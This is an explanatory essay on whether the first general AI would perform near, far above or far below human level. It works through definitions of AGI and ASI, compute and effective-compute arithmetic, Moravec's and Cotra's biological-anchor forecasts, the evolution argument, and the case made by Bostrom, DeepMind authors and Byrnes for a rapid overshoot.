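# Would general AI come out near human level, far above it or far below it?

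## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person can. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". People have since used it both for systems that rival the brain and for systems that surpass it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that many of the largest AI organisations aim to build human-level AGI in the coming decade. Much discussion of this goal assumes that enough computing power, or enough search through possible designs, will produce a system at roughly human level.

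Suppose a developer uses a new design to train its largest model yet. The model turns out to be general, in that it will attempt a tax return, a chess problem, a love letter or a proof. What determines whether it does these things worse than a child, about as well as an office worker, or better than any living expert?

A general AI can still be weak, so generality alone does not determine how a system would compare with people. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates a system's breadth (the range of tasks it can handle) from its performance (how well it does them compared with people). The paper placed the ChatGPT of 2023 and its competitors at "Emerging", the lowest level of general AI, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. AI has advanced a long way since then.

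### Three separate questions

The question of whether AI will "stop at human level" can mean three things. It can be about the starting level, which is how capable the first general system is; the crossing time, which is how long AI stays within the human range; or the ceiling, which is the point at which progress finally stops. The human range is the span of performance from a beginner to the best human. In chess, it runs from someone who learned the moves last week to the world champion.

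The answer can depend on whether the question is about the first general system, how long AI stays near human level, or where progress ends. In an invented history, the first general system matches a median adult, its successors overtake the best experts eighteen months later, and progress ends twenty years after that at a level no organisation of people could reach. An observer of this history could correctly say both that general AI came out at human level and that it stayed there only briefly.

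Mixing up the questions makes some claims look stronger than they are. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems as well as single ones. That claim is about the ceiling, so it could be true even if the first general system were mediocre and the crossing took decades. Short-term forecasts, in turn, don't establish where the ceiling is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for AI up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. If stagnation began in 2028, it could mean that AI had reached its ceiling or only that progress had slowed for a few years.

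### Designs, error and compute

Today's general models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters, or weights. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters to make similar predictions more accurate.

The loss is the error that this procedure reduces. A language model predicts the next piece of text by assigning a probability to every candidate. Its loss is normally the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is 0.69. If it gave the right word a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

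An architecture is the design of a model: its components, how they connect and how information flows through them. The same architecture can be built at different sizes. Most leading general models use one called the transformer, which has a mechanism called attention for picking out the parts of the input that matter most at each point. Architecture search means trying many designs, by hand or automatically, and keeping those that score best on a chosen measure. A scale-up means training a design again, such as one selected by a search, with much more compute, data or parameters. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so nobody tries dozens of designs at full size.

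Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Almost the same abbreviation is used for a machine's speed, in operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the total as a stock and the speed as a flow, like the litres in a bath and the litres per minute from the tap. A machine that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations per second performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ in a day.

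For a language model, the total is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of pieces of text in training, or C ≈ 6ND, a rule that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The quadrillion-per-second machine would take some 190 years to do them, so developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips side by side for weeks or months.

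Amounts of compute vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of one hundred, the difference between a village of 500 people and a city of 50,000.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference date. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same training compute counts as twice as much effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had been halving roughly every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Genewein and colleagues combine better hardware, rising investment and better algorithms, and estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

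These figures depend on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute is defined only relative to a chosen metric, such as loss on unseen text, so a different metric can give a different number. The gain from a new method may also depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines this gain as a function f(C), such that the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C. If f grows with C, a saving measured on small models understates the saving on large ones, and no single multiplier describes the improvement. Training compute is also not the only input that matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation while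 the model is in use, and less from larger models alone.

Effective compute links the starting level to the crossing time. Suppose the human range on some task is w orders of magnitude wide, meaning that a model needs 10ʷ times more effective compute to match the best human than to match a beginner. If developers add g orders of magnitude a year, AI spends about w/g years inside the range. If effective compute grows tenfold a year (g = 1), a range two orders of magnitude wide takes two years to cross and a range half an order wide takes six months; both widths are made up for illustration. AI can also skip the range entirely if a single scale-up is large enough. If the next model has a thousand times the effective compute of the last and the range spans only a factor of a hundred, the last model can fall short of a beginner while the next exceeds the best human. These calculations assume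 that more compute keeps improving ability, which some researchers doubt.

### Human level compared with whom?

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. This is a minimum standard. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already outdo people in many respects but lack breadth.

They set the bar for artificial superintelligence, or ASI, much higher. An ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about, which rules out programs that are superhuman in a single field, such as the Go player AlphaGo. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They specify a date because better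 tools and textbooks make people more capable over time, and because a group with no limit on its technology could match any level of performance by building an ASI first and handing it the problem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats from his 2014 book, requires only an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and does not mention organisations. A system somewhat better than every individual expert at everything would therefore be far above AGI as DeepMind defines it but short of its ASI. Genewein and colleagues grant that even a system that only reached expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

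The lower end also depends on which people AI is compared with. Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the level that Morris and colleagues call "Competent AGI", but the comparison groups differ. Morris and colleagues require performance at or above the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill; for writing in English, they would count only people who are literate and fluent in English. The difference hardly matters for everyday tasks, but it matters a great deal for reading a chest X-ray, which the median radiologist can do and the median adult cannot.

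A hypothetical system best illustrates how much the choice matters. It does every desk job about as well as an ordinary qualified worker in that job: it drafts contracts like an average solicitor, reads scans like an average radiologist and keeps accounts like an average bookkeeper.

| Comparison group | Where the invented system stands |
|---|---|
| Median adult | Far above on specialist work, about level on everyday tasks |
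| Median adult who has the skill | Level |
| Best professional in each field | Below |
| Tens of thousands of coordinated experts over ten years | Far below |

The same machine can therefore be far above human level, at it or far below it, depending on which people it is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists definitions that range from a typical human to the best professionals. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the share it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They caution that even the 99th percentile on all ten would not prove that a system had passed the best humans,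 because a practical sample is unlikely to include them.

The comparison depends on the test conditions as well as on which people are tested. Burnell and colleagues want humans and machines to have the same instructions and access to tools. They would also test an AI system together with its built-in software, which they admit is awkward, because a model then appears more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

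Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI, even with a better sample of people, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no canonical list of tasks or way of adding up abilities. He also argues that a claim of generality has no meaning until one specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it matters less for the question of how capable general AI would be. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is nearer to a child or to a research institute can name a group and a set of tasks and get a usable answer.

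Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that AGI and ASI need no sharp thresholds if the distance between them on a continuous scale is large. They use the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. The weighting is a choice, though, and a different one could reverse the order of two systems with very different strengths.

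### Four expectations

Researchers and commentators hold four broad expectations about how capable general AI would be. Some expect it to far exceed human level, because more compute can make digital systems faster, expand their memory and run more copies of them, or because a roughly human-level system could help create a more capable one. Others expect AI to pass through the human range gradually, with successive models performing like a novice, then a competent worker, then an expert. A more sceptical group expects scaling to stall below human level, because suitable training data run short or current methods of building models reach their limits. Still others expect no single level to describe the result, because abilities arrive unevenly and there is, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), "no clear finish line" for AGI.

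## Why compute and architecture search guarantee no particular level

The claims that general AI would come out near, far above or far below human level each need their own evidence, because nobody can infer an AI's level of ability from the amount of compute or the size of an architecture search. The compute an ability needs depends on what people know about building AI, in a way nobody knows in advance. Training reduces a model's error and architecture search looks for higher-scoring designs, but neither aims for human level.

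### Three factors

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticises forecasts of when AGI would arrive. He treats the date as depending on three factors, and not knowing any one of them is enough to make a forecast unreliable. The first is the computing power available over time, which people can graph and extend. The second is the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to measure. The third is how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge, about which he writes that "we know almost nothing".

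Yudkowsky was writing about dates, but the reasoning carries over to levels. Let A be the ability of a finished model, C the compute that went into it and K what its builders know. Then

A = f(C, K)

Anyone who claims that a certain budget will yield human-level AI is claiming that f(C, K) falls inside the human range for the K that developers happen to have. Knowing C exactly doesn't help if f is unknown. A huge C achieves almost nothing if the method is bad enough. For example, a program might look for mathematical proofs by trying every string of symbols from an alphabet of fifty. Making the computer a thousand times faster would lengthen the strings it can check by fewer than two characters. A tiny C can be enough when the method is good, as it is for a pocket calculator, which outdoes everyone at long division.

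The human brain doesn't settle how much intelligence a given amount of compute yields either. Yudkowsky is confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could make a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to use. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only about a hundred steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something, and it compensates by doing an enormous number of operations in parallel. A fast chip can do parallel work one step at a time, and it can also do sequential work that a slow parallel machine can't always split up. If he is right, an expert builder with as much compute as the brain uses would produce a mind well above human level.

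A comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts points the other way. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, cites a brief investigation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the artificial versions tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse in energy consumption and three to five orders worse in manufacturing cost. If AI follows that pattern, a brain's worth of compute would yield something well below human level. The two arguments point in opposite directions, and neither settles the question. The first is about what is possible in principle, and the second relies on measures like energy use, which are at best analogies for thinking.

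### What training and search aim at

Developers stop a training run when they run out of money or data, or when the loss stops falling. None of these stopping points is inherently tied to human ability. A language model's loss alone doesn't show whether the model could complete a tax return. Training on human-written text might keep a model near the level of the people who wrote it, but that would be an effect of the data and would need separate evidence.

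Architecture search also guarantees no particular level, because developers compare designs at small sizes and then build the winner at a large one. Suppose a developer tries many designs at a thousandth of the intended compute, on a test where beginners score 50 and the best humans score 70. Two designs tie for first place with 30 points. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 5 points to design A's score and 15 to design B's. After the three tenfold increases needed to reach full scale, A scores 45, which is below the human range, and B scores 75, which is above it. The search could not have predicted this difference because it compared the designs only at the small size, where their scores were the same.

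A careful developer would test the finalists at several sizes to see how each one's score changes with size. This improves the prediction a good deal, though the trend can change at sizes nobody has tried. It doesn't change the goal, since the developer still picks whichever design scores highest.

Developers could aim for human level by testing a model while it trains and ending the run once it matches ordinary adults. This would work only if they wanted to stop there, their tests could show when the model had reached that level, and the model passed through the human range slowly enough for someone to notice. More compute or a wider architecture search would not ensure any of these conditions.

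### Moravec's forecast

A 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec is a good test of the argument because the part about computers came true. As Yudkowsky recounts it, Moravec estimated in his book *Mind Children* that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, extrapolating from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations people understood best. He then extended the graph of computer speeds and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, with strong AI, the term then in use for human-level AI, arriving at about the same time.

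Supercomputers reached that speed well ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already running at about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second in 2002. Human-level AI did not arrive with these machines. A faster machine runs a program more quickly, but somebody still has to write or train the program, and in the 2000s nobody knew how to produce one with anything like a person's general ability. In the notation above, Moravec's forecast of C was if anything too cautious, but he had no way of forecasting f or K.

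Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended Moravec in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He gives Moravec's predicted date as 2010 to 2020. His own median at the time was around 2060, so he thought this impressive for a forecast made decades ahead about a technology with no roadmap. He has a point about the date, since someone who said "2010 or so" in 1988 was closer than most people, who gave the subject no thought. But Moravec's forecast also included a simpler claim about level, that hardware as fast as the brain would come with brain-like ability, and the machines of the 2000s showed that it need not.

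### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a far more elaborate attempt in 2020. She worked out six biological anchors, which are estimates of the compute that AGI needs, based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution, and gave each a probability of being the right guide. Her target was slightly different from AGI. She estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods, meaning one with an economic effect on the scale of raising world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

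| Anchor | Biological starting point | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Speed of the brain, with feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Speed of the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Speed of the brain, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
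| Neural network, long horizon | Speed of the brain, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the six | | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. From that speed she estimated a size of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

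training compute = F × H × D

where F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, H is the horizon and D is the number of horizons' worth of experience the model needs, which grows with its size. The horizon is how much experience the model must go through before feedback reveals whether a change to it was an improvement. For predicting the next word it is a moment, while for running a business it could be years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and one can see why from the table. Going from half a minute to a year multiplies the compute by ten million.

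The evolution anchor comes from a much rougher calculation. Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing some 10⁴ operations a second. Together they would perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared. Secondary accounts sometimes give other figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times the report's figure.

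All the anchors assume that the amount of compute found in biology is a fair guide to how much engineers will need for similar ability. This assumption looks doubtful when two anchors are applied to the same system. AlphaStar, an AI system that played the strategy game StarCraft II better than almost all human players, took about 10²³ operations to train. That is a tenth of the unadjusted computation in a human upbringing. It is also, as Cotra pointed out, less than the computation in one second of evolutionary history, which would make AlphaStar no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. She used the comparison to argue that engineers can improve enormously on evolution. It also shows that one can infer little about what a system can do from its training compute without knowing how its makers used it.

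Even the brain's speed is uncertain. Moravec's estimate and Cotra's are a factor of one hundred apart for the same organ.

Cotra was open about all this and had designed her method to spread probability over many possibilities. The medians of her six anchors, weighted by her probabilities, have a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. That figure leaves out the uncertainty within each anchor and the 10% chance that none of them would suffice.

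### A bound on the date and a misjudged rate

Karnofsky's main reply to critics was that they had mistaken the purpose of the anchors. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he says that he agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people have raised and still finds the method useful. Cotra had estimated the cost of one expensive route, training an enormous model with known methods. By the time that route becomes affordable, somebody may well have taken it or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore calls the estimate a "soft upper bound", meaning that AI could come sooner but it would be somewhat surprising if it came much later. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, because she thought some other considerations pointed to AI coming later.

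The bounding argument is a good defence of using the anchors to estimate dates, but it doesn't support the idea that AI will come out at human level. An upper bound on the compute needed for some ability means that anything above that amount should be enough for at least that ability, but it doesn't limit how much more capable the AI might be. If developers find a method that needs a thousandth of the compute Cotra estimated and use the full amount anyway, they will have a thousand times as much compute as the task requires.

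The bound also depends on the compute-heavy route working at all. Karnofsky quotes Yudkowsky, who suspected that the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3's own level, however much compute people gave it. Karnofsky thought something close to that architecture was a strong contender, and his view has held up better so far. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the scaling laws have mostly held, and the replacement for deep learning that its author thought Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. This isn't a clean test, because developers have added other kinds of training to the original method. Still, the argument that nobody knows what more compute will achieve counts against confident predictions of a stall as much as against confident predictions of success.

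According to the retrospective, Cotra's mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress. Her model had given a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on the same blog. By 2026, the retrospective found, a median in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Cotra had come close on how fast spending would rise and chip prices would fall. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, and the measured rate was about 200%, which means that a given amount of compute went three times as far each year. Her model and a later revision of it projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

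Cotra had based the low figure mainly on a single study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every sixteen months. That implies an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress because she thought researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve fastest on hard tasks, where there is more left to gain. Cotra had written that she'd spent less time on this component than on any other.

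*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds the episode partly encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have brought the model close to the forecasts that people make now. That seems fair, and it counts against any claim that progress in AI is wholly unpredictable. But the wrong input was K, the one that Yudkowsky had said was hard to measure. An error of almost three orders of magnitude could easily be the difference between a model below the human range and one above it, depending on how wide that range is.

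### What evolution's success shows about search

Evolution is the main reason to think that a search with enough compute must eventually produce general intelligence. It produced human beings without any understanding of intelligence and with a finite amount of computation. Engineers with the same amount of computation should therefore be able to do as well, and probably better, since they can borrow ideas from the human brain.

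Cotra found this fairly convincing for several reasons, and put a probability of about 90% on the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, being enough. AI had already made substantial progress on two abilities that animals evolved, recognising objects and controlling movement, using vastly less computation than evolution did. Populations in nature are far larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depends on how many creatures a habitat can feed. Survival is also a noisy test, since an animal with slightly better judgement can still get hit by a falling tree. Engineers can design trials that measure judgement directly.

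Besides compute, the argument needs a search space that contains a working design and a search that can find it. Lin (2022), in *A review of the bio anchors report*, objects that nobody knows how to specify such a space. Evolution searched among genomes, each of which, through chemistry and growth, builds a body with a brain in it. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so there are 2^6,000,000,000 possible genomes of that length, and evolution tried a vanishingly small fraction of them. It succeeded because small changes to a genome often produce a creature that still works. Engineers imitating this have to define their own space of designs. If the space is too narrow, it may leave out whatever makes brains work, and if it is too wide, even a search of 10⁴¹ operations may not find anything.

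How much weight this possibility deserves is largely a matter of intuition. A reader who replied to Lin thought that she gave it about a 50% chance and Cotra about 10%, and he called his own 5% generous. All three were judging the same history of AI, and none had a calculation that could persuade the others.

The search also has to reward the right abilities. Cotra's 90% assumes that engineers have the data and environments they need, and her 10⁴¹ operations cover only nervous systems, not the weather, predators, food and rival apes that made intelligence useful. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and most lineages reproduced without becoming clever. Some 10²⁰ to 10²² nematodes are alive today, after the same 600 million years of selection as humans. So even if evolution counts as a successful search, it usually produces organisms far below human level.

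The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth also doesn't show that repeating the process would probably succeed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), point out that people would observe a planet on which intelligence had evolved however unlikely that was, because otherwise nobody would be there to observe it. In a universe with a billion Earth-like planets, intelligent life might evolve on half of them or on only one, and in either case the inhabitants would look back on an evolutionary process that succeeded. If our own history resembles the second case, repeating it once would almost certainly fail. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, to take another invented figure, the expected number of operations needed for success is a million times the number needed for one attempt, or 10⁴⁷ instead of 10⁴¹.

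Shulman and Bostrom think evolution still provides some evidence despite this objection. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and this evidence is less affected because humans would exist even if those animals had not become intelligent. They conclude that the objection is partly or entirely overcome, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence. So evolution gives some reason to expect that a large enough search would find a general intelligence, but much less reason to expect that the first attempt would.

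A successful search might not stop at human level either. If the score rewards solving harder problems, a design that beats every human scores higher than one that only matches the best humans, and the search will keep it.

### The odds for a single run

An illustration makes it easier to see how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose a developer has one chance to train a general AI and wants it to land in the middle of the human range. The developer estimates the compute required, but the estimate is subject to an error, measured in orders of magnitude, that follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If σ is the standard deviation of the error and w is the width of the human range, also in orders of magnitude, the probability of landing inside the range is

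P = 2Φ(w / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. All the numbers in the table are for illustration.

| Width of human range (w) | Standard deviation of error (σ) | Below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 4 | 1 | 2% | 95% | 2% |

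With an error of three orders of magnitude, slightly less than the spread between Cotra's anchors, a developer would miss a target range one order wide about seven times in eight and hit one four orders wide about half the time. The chance of a hit depends on the ratio of the range's width to the uncertainty. People who think that AI will come out near human level therefore need either a wide human range or a good way of predicting what a model will do, and people who think it will miss need the reverse.

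The example overstates the uncertainty real developers face, because they can build a series of models, scaling up a little each time, and see how each turns out. The relevant error is then how far the next model might differ from the last one, which should be much smaller than three orders of magnitude. The calculation applies best to a new design that nobody has tried at scale, or to a jump so large that the previous model is a poor guide.

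Some researchers remain very uncertain even with years of results to look at. Nicholas Carlini, who works on machine learning security, argued for wide error bars in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, nor would he be surprised if they only kept getting better and cheaper in ordinary ways. He offers this as his considered judgement and does not derive it from a model.

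Wide error bars don't make every outcome equally likely, however. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* criticises people who noticed that Cotra's forecast might be wrong and concluded that they could carry on as if nothing were going to happen, when AI could just as well have come sooner than forecast, as it did. Similarly, the lack of any guarantee of human level doesn't imply that AI will overshoot it, that AI will fall short, or that the two are equally likely.

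In the table, landing above the range is as probable as landing below it only because the developer aims at the exact middle and is as likely to err high as low. Suppose instead that the range is one order of magnitude wide and the developer uses a thousand times more compute than the best estimate for its middle, perhaps because customers will pay more for a system that beats experts. With the same error of three orders of magnitude, the chance of landing above the range rises to 80%, with an 8% chance of landing inside it and a 12% chance of landing below.

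## The case that general AI would come out far above human level

People who expect general AI to far exceed human level believe that abilities far above ours are possible, and that developers would probably build a system with such abilities before they had a chance to stop. Many people who expect AI to improve gradually agree that such abilities are possible, but disagree about how suddenly AI would reach them.

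### The limits of brains

A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, and it runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. A much larger brain would have made birth more dangerous and required more food than many of our ancestors could find. A data centre can fill several warehouses and draw hundreds of megawatts, so its builders have far more space and energy to work with.

Brains are also made of slow parts. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom points out that a processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times the top firing rate of a neuron. Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 120 metres a second, while computer components can communicate at a large fraction of the speed of light. In a biological brain the size of a house, a signal would take about a tenth of a second to cross from one side to the other.

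These ratios don't translate directly into intelligence, since the brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once. But an engineer who could reproduce what the brain does with more and faster parts would have built a mind faster and larger than any human's.

Bostrom also thinks that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Our ancestors became more intelligent over millions of years, and farming, writing and science followed within about 12,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have changed the brain much. If intelligence rises slowly and civilisation follows soon after it passes some threshold, the first species to build one will have only just passed that threshold, and its intelligence will be a poor guide to how intelligent a mind can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly places the village idiot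 and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond both.

People with brains like ours lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time before anyone farmed, so civilisation probably needed something besides intelligence, such as a stable climate, larger populations or knowledge built up over generations. Humans may therefore be some way above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, but that gives no reason to think they are near the highest level possible.

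Differences in quantity can be decisive, even between minds that can do the same kinds of thinking. A mathematician will never finish a proof that would take her two thousand years, even if she could understand every step. This matters because some people object that nothing lies above humans in kind, since a person with enough time, pens and paper can work through any argument or model any system. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk and thinks the first AGI could well be strongly superintelligent, accepts this in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) and regards the limits of human memory and processing as matters of quantity.

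### What digital systems gain from more compute

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve. A language model can already take in several books in seconds. More compute can make a system think faster, by speeding up each step or running more steps in parallel. A system can also hold far more in working memory than a person, and today's systems have memorised large parts of the internet. A system can also move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running.

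The ability to be copied may be AI's most important advantage. If a hospital takes fifteen years to train an excellent surgeon, training the next one takes another fifteen. But a developer can copy an excellent AI system, along with everything it has learned, and run as many copies as the hardware allows. If the copies are alike, they can also learn from one another's experience by averaging the changes each would make to its parameters.

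Digital systems have disadvantages too. Brains compute with continuous physical signals, which could in principle use less energy than digital circuits. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form deep, compact models of the world because they can communicate only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads. A machine that can take in and put out enormous amounts of data may not need such models and may never form them. Training on human text seems to give AI systems some of our abstractions, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

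Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives and organisations of AI systems. Their view allows for individual systems to level off near human ability, as long as large numbers of them together could do more than people can.

If recent trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Genewein and colleagues calculate that, for every AI instance developers can run today, they could then run more instances than there are people on Earth. How much the extra instances would add depends on the task. A million copies could check a million lines of evidence at once, but crowds do less well at work that is hard to divide. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, even though strong young players advised them.

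The DeepMind report only partly supports the expectation that general AI would be far above human level. It says that diminishing returns or limits on the growth of effective compute may determine where progress ends, and that current methods could reach their limits by the end of this decade. Its conclusion is also about how capable AI could eventually become, so anyone who expects the first general systems to be far above human level needs a further reason to think that developers would pass human level quickly.

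### Five hundred lifetimes of compute

One such reason is that developers may already have far more compute than a human-level mind needs. On Cotra's estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a person has used roughly

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

by the age of thirty. A published estimate for a large training run in 2025 is about 5 × 10²⁶, or some 500 human lifetimes. Buying one lifetime's worth is not especially expensive. By one estimate from 2025, 3 × 10²³ operations, about a third of the figure above, cost around $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later.

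Training with 500 lifetimes of compute doesn't necessarily make a model 500 times as able as a person, because the comparison counts operations and ignores how well each learner uses them. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas a language model starts with random parameters. If the model's learning method is a thousand times less efficient than a brain's, 500 lifetimes of compute produces half a lifetime of learning. Cotra's own median for the lifetime anchor was 10²⁸ operations, twenty times as many as the 2025 run used, so by that estimate developers had no spare compute.

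Even with a method as efficient as the brain's, ability would probably rise much more slowly than compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability when AI systems are matching top humans. (One standard deviation separates an average person from someone who outperforms about 84% of people.) Suppose one lifetime of compute produces average human ability and Greenblatt's rate holds above that level. Then 500 times as much compute, or 2.7 tenfold increases, would add 3.2 standard deviations. The resulting AI would be about as able as the best of 1,700 people, which is well within the human range.

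The estimate of the brain's speed also matters. With Moravec's 10¹³ operations a second, the same run contains 50,000 lifetimes.

### Byrnes's argument for an overshoot

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn the way the brain does, thinks developers will one day have a lot of spare compute. He argued in 2025 that large language models will never become superintelligent, no matter how much compute and additional training developers give them. He expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the one in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and guesses this will take 5 to 25 years.

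Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body, so he infers that the core of the algorithm must be fairly simple. Humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex makes this possible, but no simulation based on them has done anything of much practical use.

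Byrnes guesses that a human-level system built on this algorithm could run, and even learn from scratch, on hardware equivalent to about one gaming graphics card. He puts the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². The large run of 2025 used enough compute for 25,000 such trainings. Spread over thirty years, 2 × 10²² operations is about 2 × 10¹³ a second, so Byrnes's guess is close to Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed and far below Cotra's.

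Whoever got the algorithm working could then quickly make the system larger and faster, or run many copies and merge what they learned. Byrnes expects the step from a system that first looks relevant to AGI to a superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research. That might mean two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points in the same week. The superintelligence he describes could work out an unfamiliar subject for itself, much faster and more deeply than a person could, though it would not start out knowing everything.

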